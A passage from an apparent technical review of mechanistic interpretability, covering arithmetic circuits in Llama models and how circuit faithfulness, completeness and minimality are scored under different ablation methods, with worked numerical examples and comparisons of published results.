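Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how late information about the numbers can reach the last position without making the answer wrong. They divided Llama 3 8B into three stages. In the first, no position receives information about the numbers at other positions. In the second, the last position can attend to the others, and in the third it can attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text.

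For the first stage, they replaced the residual stream at each position with its average over many prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. At the position of 42 in "42 + 20 + 15 =", the average still reflects 42 and the fact that the task is a sum of three numbers, but not 20 or 15. It also reflects the operators, which are the same in all the prompts. The method therefore tests only when information about the numbers moves between positions, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a head in layer 2 copies the operator.

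On A + B + C, the first stage could last through layer 14, counting from 0, and the second needed only layers 15 and 16. Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the same arrangement to other expressions and to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of each full model's correct answers that this arrangement preserved.

| Expression | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
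| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Llama 3 8B gets only 29.6% of A − B + C prompts right, so the low figure for those prompts may reflect an inconsistent method in the full model. Multiplication is the weakest of the two-number operations in both models. This is consistent with the multiplication circuit of Nikankin and colleagues, which includes heads before and after the two permitted layers.

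The two studies also agree on individual heads. Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and still get 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C. The remaining five include the two that Nikankin and colleagues had found for the first and second numbers, and a third that attends to C. Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last position's attention in one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact. Accuracy fell sharply on every task when they blocked it in layer 15, and on all but two when they blocked it in layer 16.

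Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary with a different method. On three-digit additions in Llama 3 8B, switching off all attention in the last 15 layers preserved at least 99.9% of the right answers. Switching it off in one more layer reduced accuracy to about zero.

The three-stage arrangement fails on some prompts that the full model answers correctly at least 99% of the time. It preserves all the right answers to "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% of those to a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.1% of those to a short Python program that adds two variables. In the Python case, the model may need to link each variable name to its number before layer 15, which the first stage prevents. In the older models Pythia and GPT-J, the best versions of the arrangement need seven or eight layers of transfer instead of two, and preserve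 only 62% and 65% of right answers on addition.

The result also depends heavily on the averaging. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to keep the positions separate, such as passing the original embeddings straight to the end of the first stage, and none preserved any correct answers. The early layers evidently do some necessary work on the context. The experiment shows only that this work need not involve the values of the other numbers.

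### Three numbers and a worked example

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts with a worked example, such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". The example raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1% in Pythia-12B and, with larger numbers, from 30.0% to 76.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only the problems that a model solved with the example but not without it, and patched activations from the run with the example into the run without it. Their method therefore finds the components through which the example helps, which may not be the ones that compute the sum.

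In Pythia-12B, the largest early effect was in the first MLP at the 8, the result given in the example. The effect then moved to the final equals sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about the numbers in the sum itself reaches the equals sign in layers 14 to 16, as in the other studies.

Polyakov and colleagues argue that the example conveys the format of the answer more than any arithmetic. When they replaced the 8 with 15, Pythia-12B still solved 37.4% of the selected problems. When they replaced the 8 with "eight", which is correct but in the wrong format, the model solved 30.6%. The difference is small, and because the model often answered in the wrong format after seeing "eight", some of the apparent errors may have been correct answers written as words.

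A second experiment supports them better. The researchers averaged the outputs of influential heads over many worked examples with different operations, then added this single vector to the model when the prompt contained no example. Accuracy on Pythia-12B's numeral prompts rose from 48.6% to 64.3%, the same as with a real example. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 30.0% to 55.0%, well short of the 76.7% with a real example, so the vector does not capture everything the example contributes.

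The three-stage arrangement shows that, when adding three numbers, the model need not first compute A + B at the position of B, though it could still do so at the last position. In Pythia-12B, the logit lens shows partial sums mainly at the equals signs, in late layers. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that intermediate results in Llama 3.2 3B are easiest to read in the deeper layers.

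### The common picture and its limits

In the arithmetic studies, attention heads around the middle of the network move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later MLPs build the answer. De Varda and colleagues call the internals of numeric arithmetic well characterised. That is fair for this broad pattern, but the studies disagree on several details.

Findings differ on how many numbers the heads fetch. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model. In 64% of additions, only one of the two numbers ever became the top token after an attention layer. They suggest that the model may treat one number as the input to a function and gradually transform the other. But the logit lens can miss information that the model does not store as an output token, and in Llama 3 8B separate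 heads clearly fetch both numbers.

The logit lens can also make a component look more important than it is. Mamidanna and colleagues found two late heads, in layers 26 and 28, whose outputs point to the right answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that removing either one leaves accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the MLP in layer 20 lowers it to 73.7%.

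This account may also hold only for models that are good at arithmetic, since Baeumel and colleagues found no clear division between attention and MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which can hardly add. The need for single-token numbers further limits which models can be studied. Rai and colleagues, for example, ran their arithmetic experiments only on Llama 3.1 8B.

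## How faithfulness is scored

A faithfulness score compares three values of some measure of performance, so a score of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of the sums right. The score depends on which measure the researchers choose and on what they substitute for the parts they ablate.

### The standard formula

Let *m* be a measure of performance averaged over a set of prompts, such as the logit difference. Researchers compute it for the full model *M*, for the circuit *C* with everything else ablated, and for the model with every component ablated, written ∅. The value of m(C) means little alone, since a logit difference of 3 may be nearly all of one model's preference for the right answer and a small part of another's. Dividing by m(M) gives a common scale. But a model with everything ablated can still do fairly well on some measures. On yes-or-no questions it will be right about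 half the time, so even a useless circuit would get about 50% or more. The standard score therefore subtracts m(∅) from both values:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

The formula divides the circuit's improvement over the fully ablated model by the improvement that all the components make together. Mueller and colleagues prefer it to a plain difference between circuit and model because it gives the scores 0 and 1 a fixed meaning.

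The baseline m(∅) is the model's performance with everything ablated, so it depends on the ablation method. Hanna and colleagues ablate with activations from a counterfactual prompt, so their m(∅) is the model's performance when it runs on that prompt. If the prompt is "21 + 17 =", the model will give 38 a much higher logit than 158. Suppose the logit of 158 minus the logit of 38 is +11 for the full model and −9 with everything ablated. A circuit that gives the two answers equal logits then scores (0 + 9)/(11 + 9) = 0.45. If the ablation had instead made the full model's two logits equal, m(∅) would be 0 and the same circuit would score 0.

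The baseline should also ablate only components that the circuit test could ablate. Naganna and colleagues left the heads and early layers intact in their keep-only test, but computed m(∅) by ablating all heads and neurons. Their score of 0 therefore does not correspond to a circuit with no late neurons. If full ablation gave 0.4 and ablating only the late neurons gave 0.7, an empty set of neurons would already score 0.5. Scoring random sets of the same size is a good check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beats all 100.

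### The measure used for arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues define *m* as the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any token, as a proxy for accuracy. They use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so m(M) is always 1.

An invented example shows how loosely this can track accuracy. Suppose that with everything ablated, the right answer has a logit of 8 on every prompt and the top token has 20, so m(∅) = 0.4. With the circuit kept, the right answer has 24.4 and a wrong answer has 25, so m(C) = 0.976. The faithfulness is

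$$F=\frac{0.976-0.4}{1-0.4}=0.96,$$

yet the circuit never ranks the right answer first. A circuit that got 96% of the prompts right and fell back to 0.4 on the others would have the same score. Nothing suggests that the circuits in Llama 3 8B are like the first of these cases, but the score alone can't rule it out.

Adding a constant to every logit also changes the ratio, even though it has no effect on the predictions of the model or the circuit, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If we subtract 15 from every logit in the example, m(C) becomes 9.4/10 = 0.94 and m(∅) becomes −7/5 = −1.4. The faithfulness then rises from 0.96 to 0.975.

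The measure also reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the right answer ranks first, by any margin. A circuit that is much more or much less confident than the model can therefore get a perfect score.

### The same circuit on other measures

To compare this measure with the alternatives, suppose the full model gives 158 a logit of 25, 157 a logit of 22 and 38 a logit of 13. The circuit gives them logits of 24.4, 25 and 12.4, respectively. With everything ablated, 158 and 38 both have a logit of 8, and another token has the highest logit, 20. The table shows four scores for this circuit, again using invented numbers and ignoring the small probabilities of other tokens.

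| Measure | Full model | Circuit | Nothing kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer's logit ÷ largest logit | 1 | 0.976 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Logit of 158 minus logit of 38 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.82 | not needed | 0.82 (0 is best) |

The logit difference measures whether a circuit keeps the model's preference between two chosen answers. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't affect it, but it ignores every other token, so here it doesn't show that the circuit answers 157. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name to the wrong one, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.

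*The Validation Gap* scores its arithmetic circuits by the share of the logit difference they recover. Its search starts with the 100 highest-ranked edges and adds 20 at a time until the score lies between 99% and 101%. Because the search stops only when the score is in that range, the more informative results are how many edges it took and whether the score stays there when more edges are added or the prompts change.

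Accuracy measures only how often the right answer is ranked first. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) scores faithfulness by dividing the circuit's accuracy by the full model's, on a task that requires tracking which object is where. The circuit in the language model Llama-7B got 69% right and the full model got 66%, which gives a faithfulness of 1.05. The circuit and the model may still have been right on different prompts, and the ratio doesn't measure error agreement, the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces.

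KL divergence measures how closely a circuit matches the model's whole probability distribution, including its uncertainty and mistakes. This makes it the most demanding of the four metrics, but also sensitive to differences unrelated to arithmetic. A circuit that always gives the right number scores worse if it puts more probability than the model does on a space before the number. The score is also hard to interpret, because a divergence of 0.82 doesn't show how much of the behaviour remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses KL divergence for faithfulness and reports accuracy and the correct token's probability separately.

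Some papers use a different formula as well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, define faithfulness as

$$1-\frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)},$$

where *F* now stands for performance. This rewards closeness in either direction, so a circuit at 80% of the model's performance and one at 120% both score 0.8. But it has no baseline. If the full model has a performance of 1 and a fully ablated one has 0.4, keeping nothing already scores 0.4. They name KL divergence as their metric, but the model's divergence from itself is zero, which would make the formula undefined, so *F* has to be some other measure. Since the comparison is with the model and not with the right answers, a circuit can score well even when the model does badly, as theirs did before fine-tuning.

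Without a baseline, the score also depends on how strongly the model prefers the right answer. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a value of 13.51 for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 13.19 for its circuit, a faithfulness of 97.6%. Another full model in the same comparison, also a version of GPT-2, has a value of only 3.46, so the same shortfall of 0.32 would give its circuit a score of about 91%.

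### Averages over prompts

One way to score faithfulness over many prompts is to divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Another is to compute the percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit difference is 10 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 8 and 1.1. The first method gives 4.55/5.05, or 90%. The second averages 80% and 1,100%, which gives 590%. Wang and colleagues used the first method to get their 87% for the IOI circuit, while *The Validation Gap* uses the second. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gives the IOI circuit a substantially higher score, and that on a few prompts the circuit recovers tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference.

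Dividing the averages is more stable, but it lets errors cancel. A circuit that recovered nothing on half the prompts and twice the model's logit difference on the others could score exactly 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by measuring the distance between circuit and model on each prompt, for example $|s(M)-s(C)|$ for a score *s*, and averaging the distances. A lower average means a more faithful circuit.

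### What replaces the ablated parts

Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is the simplest option. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy network in which one part does the whole task and another outputs the same number on every prompt. Setting that number to zero could ruin the answer, even though it holds no information about the prompt. Replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing, because the two values are the same.

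Zero ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* searched for circuits in small transformers in which most of the weights are zero. For the same loss on the task, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With so many parts to choose from, a search can find some whose removal happens to push the output toward the right answer. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads scored well when only those heads were kept, but removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit.

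Mean ablation replaces an output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. Nikankin and colleagues average over prompts with all four operations, which removes most of the information about which operation is in the prompt. Averaging over subtractions alone would have kept that information, as a counterfactual with the same operator does.

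An average over IOI prompts would likewise preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect, so Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names. They also averaged each sentence template separately, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its real output on another prompt, either a random one or a matched counterfactual. The component does produce this value, but it holds information about the wrong problem. If the other parts of Llama 3 8B have their outputs from "21 + 17 =", they stop supporting 158 and may support 38 instead. Miller and colleagues show the effect on a task in which Pythia 2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing, when the whole model is mean-ablated,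 but zero when it is resample-ablated, because the replacement always comes from an athlete in a different sport.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists Gaussian noise, which researchers add to the prompt's embeddings. The paper used zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation to check whether the results held.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing gives later components misleading information, which either points to a different prompt or creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needs the component.

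Their method replaces the output with a constant, chosen to do as little damage as possible:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),M(x)\big).$$

Here $M_a(x)$ is the model's output on prompt *x* with the component fixed at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the normal output, for instance by KL divergence. In practice, *a* starts at the average activation and gradient descent improves it. Because *a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing.

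No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. If a method draws its replacements at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the individual values, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member, which is the loss from $a^*$. This applies to zero, mean and random resample ablation, but not to matched counterfactuals, which depend on the prompt.

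For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, it allowed a KL divergence 62% lower than mean ablation did and 32% lower than counterfactual ablation did. Li and Janson conclude that much of the damage in earlier tests came from spoofing.

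Optimal ablation is therefore a good way to find out how well a circuit could do with the least misleading background. But it is the most lenient test, and the researchers fit the constants on the task itself. A constant can't encode that the answer is 158, but it could push the output towards numbers in general, and so do part of the task that a different ablation would have left to the circuit.

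### How much the choice changes the score

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under three types of ablation. It used the standard formula with the logit difference and calculated m(∅) separately for each type.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
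| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The edge-pruning circuit's score is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation. The 26 heads score well under mean ablation but worst under resample ablation. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues selected the EAP-IG and edge-pruning circuits by their resample scores. Even so, the results do not match Hanna and colleagues' expectation that mean ablation and patching would give similar results. Which circuit scores best depends on the ablation method, so a paper that used only one method could mislead readers about which is best.

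Miller and colleagues had already found this kind of sensitivity in 2024. They describe an ablation test by six choices:

- **Granularity.** The parts may be whole heads and MLPs, the separate inputs of each head, single neurons or other features.
- **Type of component.** Researchers can ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output.
- **Replacement value.** This may be zero, an average, a value from another prompt or a noisy one.
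- **Token positions.** The ablation may apply at every position or only where the circuit's description says that a part is inactive.
- **Direction.** Researchers can damage a normal run, or insert activations from a normal run into a counterfactual one.
- **Set.** They can intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of ablation choices. Wang and colleagues got their faithfulness score of 87% by ablating heads outside the circuit at specific positions, replacing their outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose to nearly 150%. Ablating edges is the more literal test, because the IOI circuit is a proposal about which heads send information to which others. Ablating only heads keeps every connection between the circuit's own heads, including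 those the proposal leaves out.

Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated heads. Ablating at all positions also lowered the scores. The circuit scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name came first, and when the averages used in mean ablation came from more prompts. They suggest that an average over a few prompts still points to particular wrong names, while an average over many removes the information. The 87% corresponds to averages over a handful of prompts.

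What counts as a good result depends on whether the test changes activations inside or outside the circuit, and whether it damages a normal run or inserts activations from a different prompt. For example, inserting the circuit's activations from "226 - 68 =" into a run on "21 + 17 =" should produce 158. This insertion test is easier to pass because the inserted activations can also reach the output through connections that are not in the circuit.

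*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) defines a measure of necessity called "kill", which is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar measure called completeness, for which the best score is 0.

### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that these choices change what the circuit has to do, as well as how accurately we measure it. They show this with a toy transformer, also used by Conmy and colleagues, that outputs the fraction of earlier characters that are "x". One edge transmits only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which replaces that information with an identical copy.

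Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuit as the one required under zero ablation, but searched for it using replacement values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the search and adapted two of the three search methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. Both circuits are correct, but the first includes the steps that compute positions and the second omits them. A set of prompts therefore has no single best circuit unless the ablation is also specified.

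If every reference prompt is a sum, the average outputs that replace the ablated parts may still favour numbers over words. The circuit then only has to select the right number. An ablation that removed this preference might require a larger circuit for the same sums.

A commenter on Miller and colleagues' post about the paper argued that any question asked clearly enough has a correct ablation. For example, one would use zero ablation to find out what is needed to produce the behaviour from scratch. Miller agreed and said this was what they had meant. On this view, the scores in the table above don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions. "These heads are enough when the others have their average output over arithmetic prompts" is a precise claim that another researcher can check. It is narrower than "these heads are the arithmetic circuit", but it doesn't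 become false when the score drops under another ablation.

This answer works for the choice of replacement value, but it doesn't justify every choice. Few research questions give a reason to average over seven prompts rather than a hundred, or to care whether averaging comes before dividing. A score that changes a lot with such details deserves less trust. Another commenter noted that even "mean ablation" is incomplete without a dataset, since an average over ordinary web text would remove much of what an average over IOI prompts keeps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit will be right for all of these tests.

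### Scores above 1

A circuit can score above 1, meaning it does better on the measure than the full model, because models contain components that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and speculate that these heads help the model hedge. A circuit without them will favor the right name more strongly than the full model does.

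*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small model, on sentences that at first mislead the reader. A circuit needed many hundreds of features to score close to 1. A score near 1 would be better than 3.48 if the aim is to explain how the model behaves, because a circuit that scores 3.48 is missing the parts of the model that bring the score down.

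Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two aims. Some want to find the parts that help the model answer correctly, and others want every part that affects the answer, whether it helps or hurts. A score of 1.2 is good for the first aim, but for the second it suggests that the circuit is missing parts. The arithmetic measure of Nikankin and colleagues is capped at 1, so a circuit that favors the right answer more strongly than the model does gets the same score as one that matches the model.

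### What a paper has to state

To make a faithfulness score interpretable, a paper has to state which parts of the model the researchers kept, including any layers or MLPs they never ablated. It has to say whether they cut nodes or edges, and at which positions, and give the replacement values and the prompts those values came from. It also has to give the formula, the three values that go into it and the order of averaging. The paper needs to report the spread across prompts and the score of a random set of parts of the same size. If the measure is not accuracy, the paper should also report the circuit's accuracy.

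For the subtraction circuit in Llama 3 8B, such a statement would specify that the researchers kept six heads and all the MLPs, replaced the output of every other head with its average at the same position over prompts with all four operations, and tested the circuit on 100 subtractions that the full model gets right. It would also give the average ratio of the right answer's logit to the largest logit, for the circuit and for the fully ablated model, and the number of the 100 subtractions that the circuit answered correctly.

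## What a high score can leave out: missing parts and the model's mistakes

A high faithfulness score doesn't show whether parts outside the circuit could do the same job, or whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The score also depends very little on prompts the model gets wrong, since most tests contain few or none.

### Sufficient but incomplete

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to explain the problem. It has two identical circuits, A and B, and succeeds if either one works. In subtraction, these could be two separate routes that carry 68 to the last position. Suppose the logit difference is 10 when at least one route is intact and 0 when neither is. Circuit A alone gives 10, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But ablating A in the full model still leaves a difference of 10, because B is intact. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a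 description that mentions only A leaves out half of the mechanism.

Their test of completeness damages the circuit and the model in the same way and compares the results. Let *F* be the average logit difference, and let $M\setminus K$ be the model with the components in *K* ablated. A circuit *C* is complete if the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset *K* of *C*. If *C* is A and *K* is also A, the circuit is empty and gives 0, while the model still has B and gives 10. The score is 10, so A is incomplete. The circuit that contains both A and B passes for every *K*. When *K* is the whole circuit, this becomes a test of necessity: the model without the circuit should do no better than a model with everything ablated.

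Minimality needs a similar precaution. Removing one component of A from the combined circuit has no effect, since B is enough, and the same is true of each component of B. A simple test would therefore call every component superfluous. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether, for each component *v*, there is some set *K* whose removal makes *v* matter:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large.}$$

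With B removed, losing one component of A lowers the logit difference from 10 to 0, so that component belongs in the circuit. Without a minimality requirement, the full model would always be the best circuit, because it is perfectly faithful and complete.

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has 26 heads and about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function gave small incompleteness scores. But a greedy search, which built up a subset *K* one head at a time to maximize the score, found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the completeness test. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the full logit difference.

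Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the larger circuit. But tests that removed random sets or whole groups of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit.

Many later papers test completeness only by removing the whole circuit and measuring the damage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* because a small sample of subsets can be misleading. However, it can't replace a test of sufficiency, because a circuit with missing parts can pass it. Subtraction needs both numbers, so removing only the heads that carry 68 would ruin the answer, and a circuit made up of just those heads would pass.

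Chen and colleagues call a case like this an AND gate, and a case like A and B an OR gate. The smallest faithful circuit must include every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out backups. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must instead include every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate.

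Most searches patch by overwriting parts of a normal run, which makes them more likely to miss interchangeable parts. According to Chen and colleagues, ACDC and edge pruning then find only some of the inputs to an OR gate, and attribution patching finds none, since the slope for each input is zero while the other is present. They propose also searching in the opposite direction, by restoring parts in a counterfactual run. An edge that only this second search finds belongs to an OR gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

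### Backup heads and self-repair

Real models have such backups. In GPT-2 small, three heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the originals. The rest are more varied, and one mainly attends to the wrong name.

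*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to the two heads that normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. After the ablation, they lowered it less, and one began to help.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers also compensate for an ablated attention layer in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

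Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect, called self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the right token's logit, not counting its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes. It was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

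Some self-repair comes from normalisation rather than from backup parts. Before the final matrix produces the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the other components' outputs makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the repair of direct effects. Llama models normalise in the same way, so this should affect arithmetic experiments on them too.

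Because of self-repair, ablating one head at a time can make a head look less important than it is. If a head contributes 0.5 but the model repairs 0.3 of the loss, the measured effect is only 0.2, and the head ranks below one that contributes 0.3 with no repair. Removing either of the two late heads in Llama 3 8B that point to the right sum does not affect accuracy, but the heads may be irrelevant or the rest of the model may make up for the loss. Removing both together and checking whether the direct effects of later components rise would help distinguish these explanations.

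### Tests on six published circuits

Claudia Shi and colleagues turned these requirements into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on 40% to 60% of prompts. For the independence test, they ablate the circuit and check whether the remaining model's score on a prompt is still related to the full model's score. If the circuit alone performed the task, the two scores should be unrelated.

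The test for minimality adds a random path, assumed to be useless, to the circuit and measures how much removing one of the path's edges changes the score. Repeating this many times gives a range of changes for useless edges. An edge of the real circuit counts as unnecessary if the change from removing it isn't clearly outside that range.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
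| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming a Python function's next argument) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The IOI and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without changing faithfulness much.

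The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also fairly weak evidence, since it means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one.

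The circuits did better on easier tests against random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it. So these circuits pick out important parts of the model, even though they are incomplete and contain unnecessary edges.

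Necessity scores also need careful interpretation. Ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit with counterfactual activations did more damage than ablating the whole model that way, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing only the circuit's activations mixes signals from two prompts, which may be worse for the model than consistent signals from the wrong prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

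### Guarantees by proof

All these tests use samples of prompts and replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove statements about every input in a continuous region. They join the model and the circuit into one network and give it to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. If the verifier shows that the outputs of the model and the circuit never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the circuit is faithful throughout the region.

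One guarantee covers small changes to the input, with fixed replacement values for the ablated parts. Another keeps the inputs fixed and covers every replacement value the ablated parts could produce on inputs in a given region. The researchers can also combine the two.

Hadad and colleagues also define several degrees of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any one component makes it unfaithful. Such a circuit can still contain unnecessary components, because two components may cancel each other out, so that removing either one spoils the answer but removing both does no harm. Subset minimality rules this out by requiring that removing any group of components makes the circuit unfaithful. The strongest version requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the model. They prove that a simple greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can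 never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Their combined guarantee meets this requirement under certain conditions.

The experiments used small vision models. The network for handwritten digits has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The other three networks have 8, 48 and 72 filters, which are the units the researchers kept or removed. For the digits, the region contained every image that differed from one of three test images by at most 0.01 per pixel value. The circuit's logit for the right digit had to stay within 2 of the model's. An ordinary search took less than a second, but only 19% of its circuits met this condition across the whole region. A search with a proof at every step took about ten minutes, and all of its circuits met the condition. They averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary search.

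Llama 3 8B has more than 700,000 times as many parameters as the digit network, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. A proof about small changes to the input would also be less useful for short arithmetic problems than for images, because there is no prompt between "226 - 68 =" and "227 - 68 =". Researchers can instead run the circuit on every prompt with operands from 0 to 300. A guarantee about every possible replacement value would be more informative, but it is also infeasible for a model of this size.

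For the classification tasks, Hadad and colleagues used only images that the model classified correctly. Their guarantees therefore apply to those images and inputs close to them, and don't establish whether a circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by recording, for each prompt, which answer in a fixed set had the highest logit in the full model and which had the highest in the circuit. They calculated agreement separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as agreeing only if it gave the same wrong answer.

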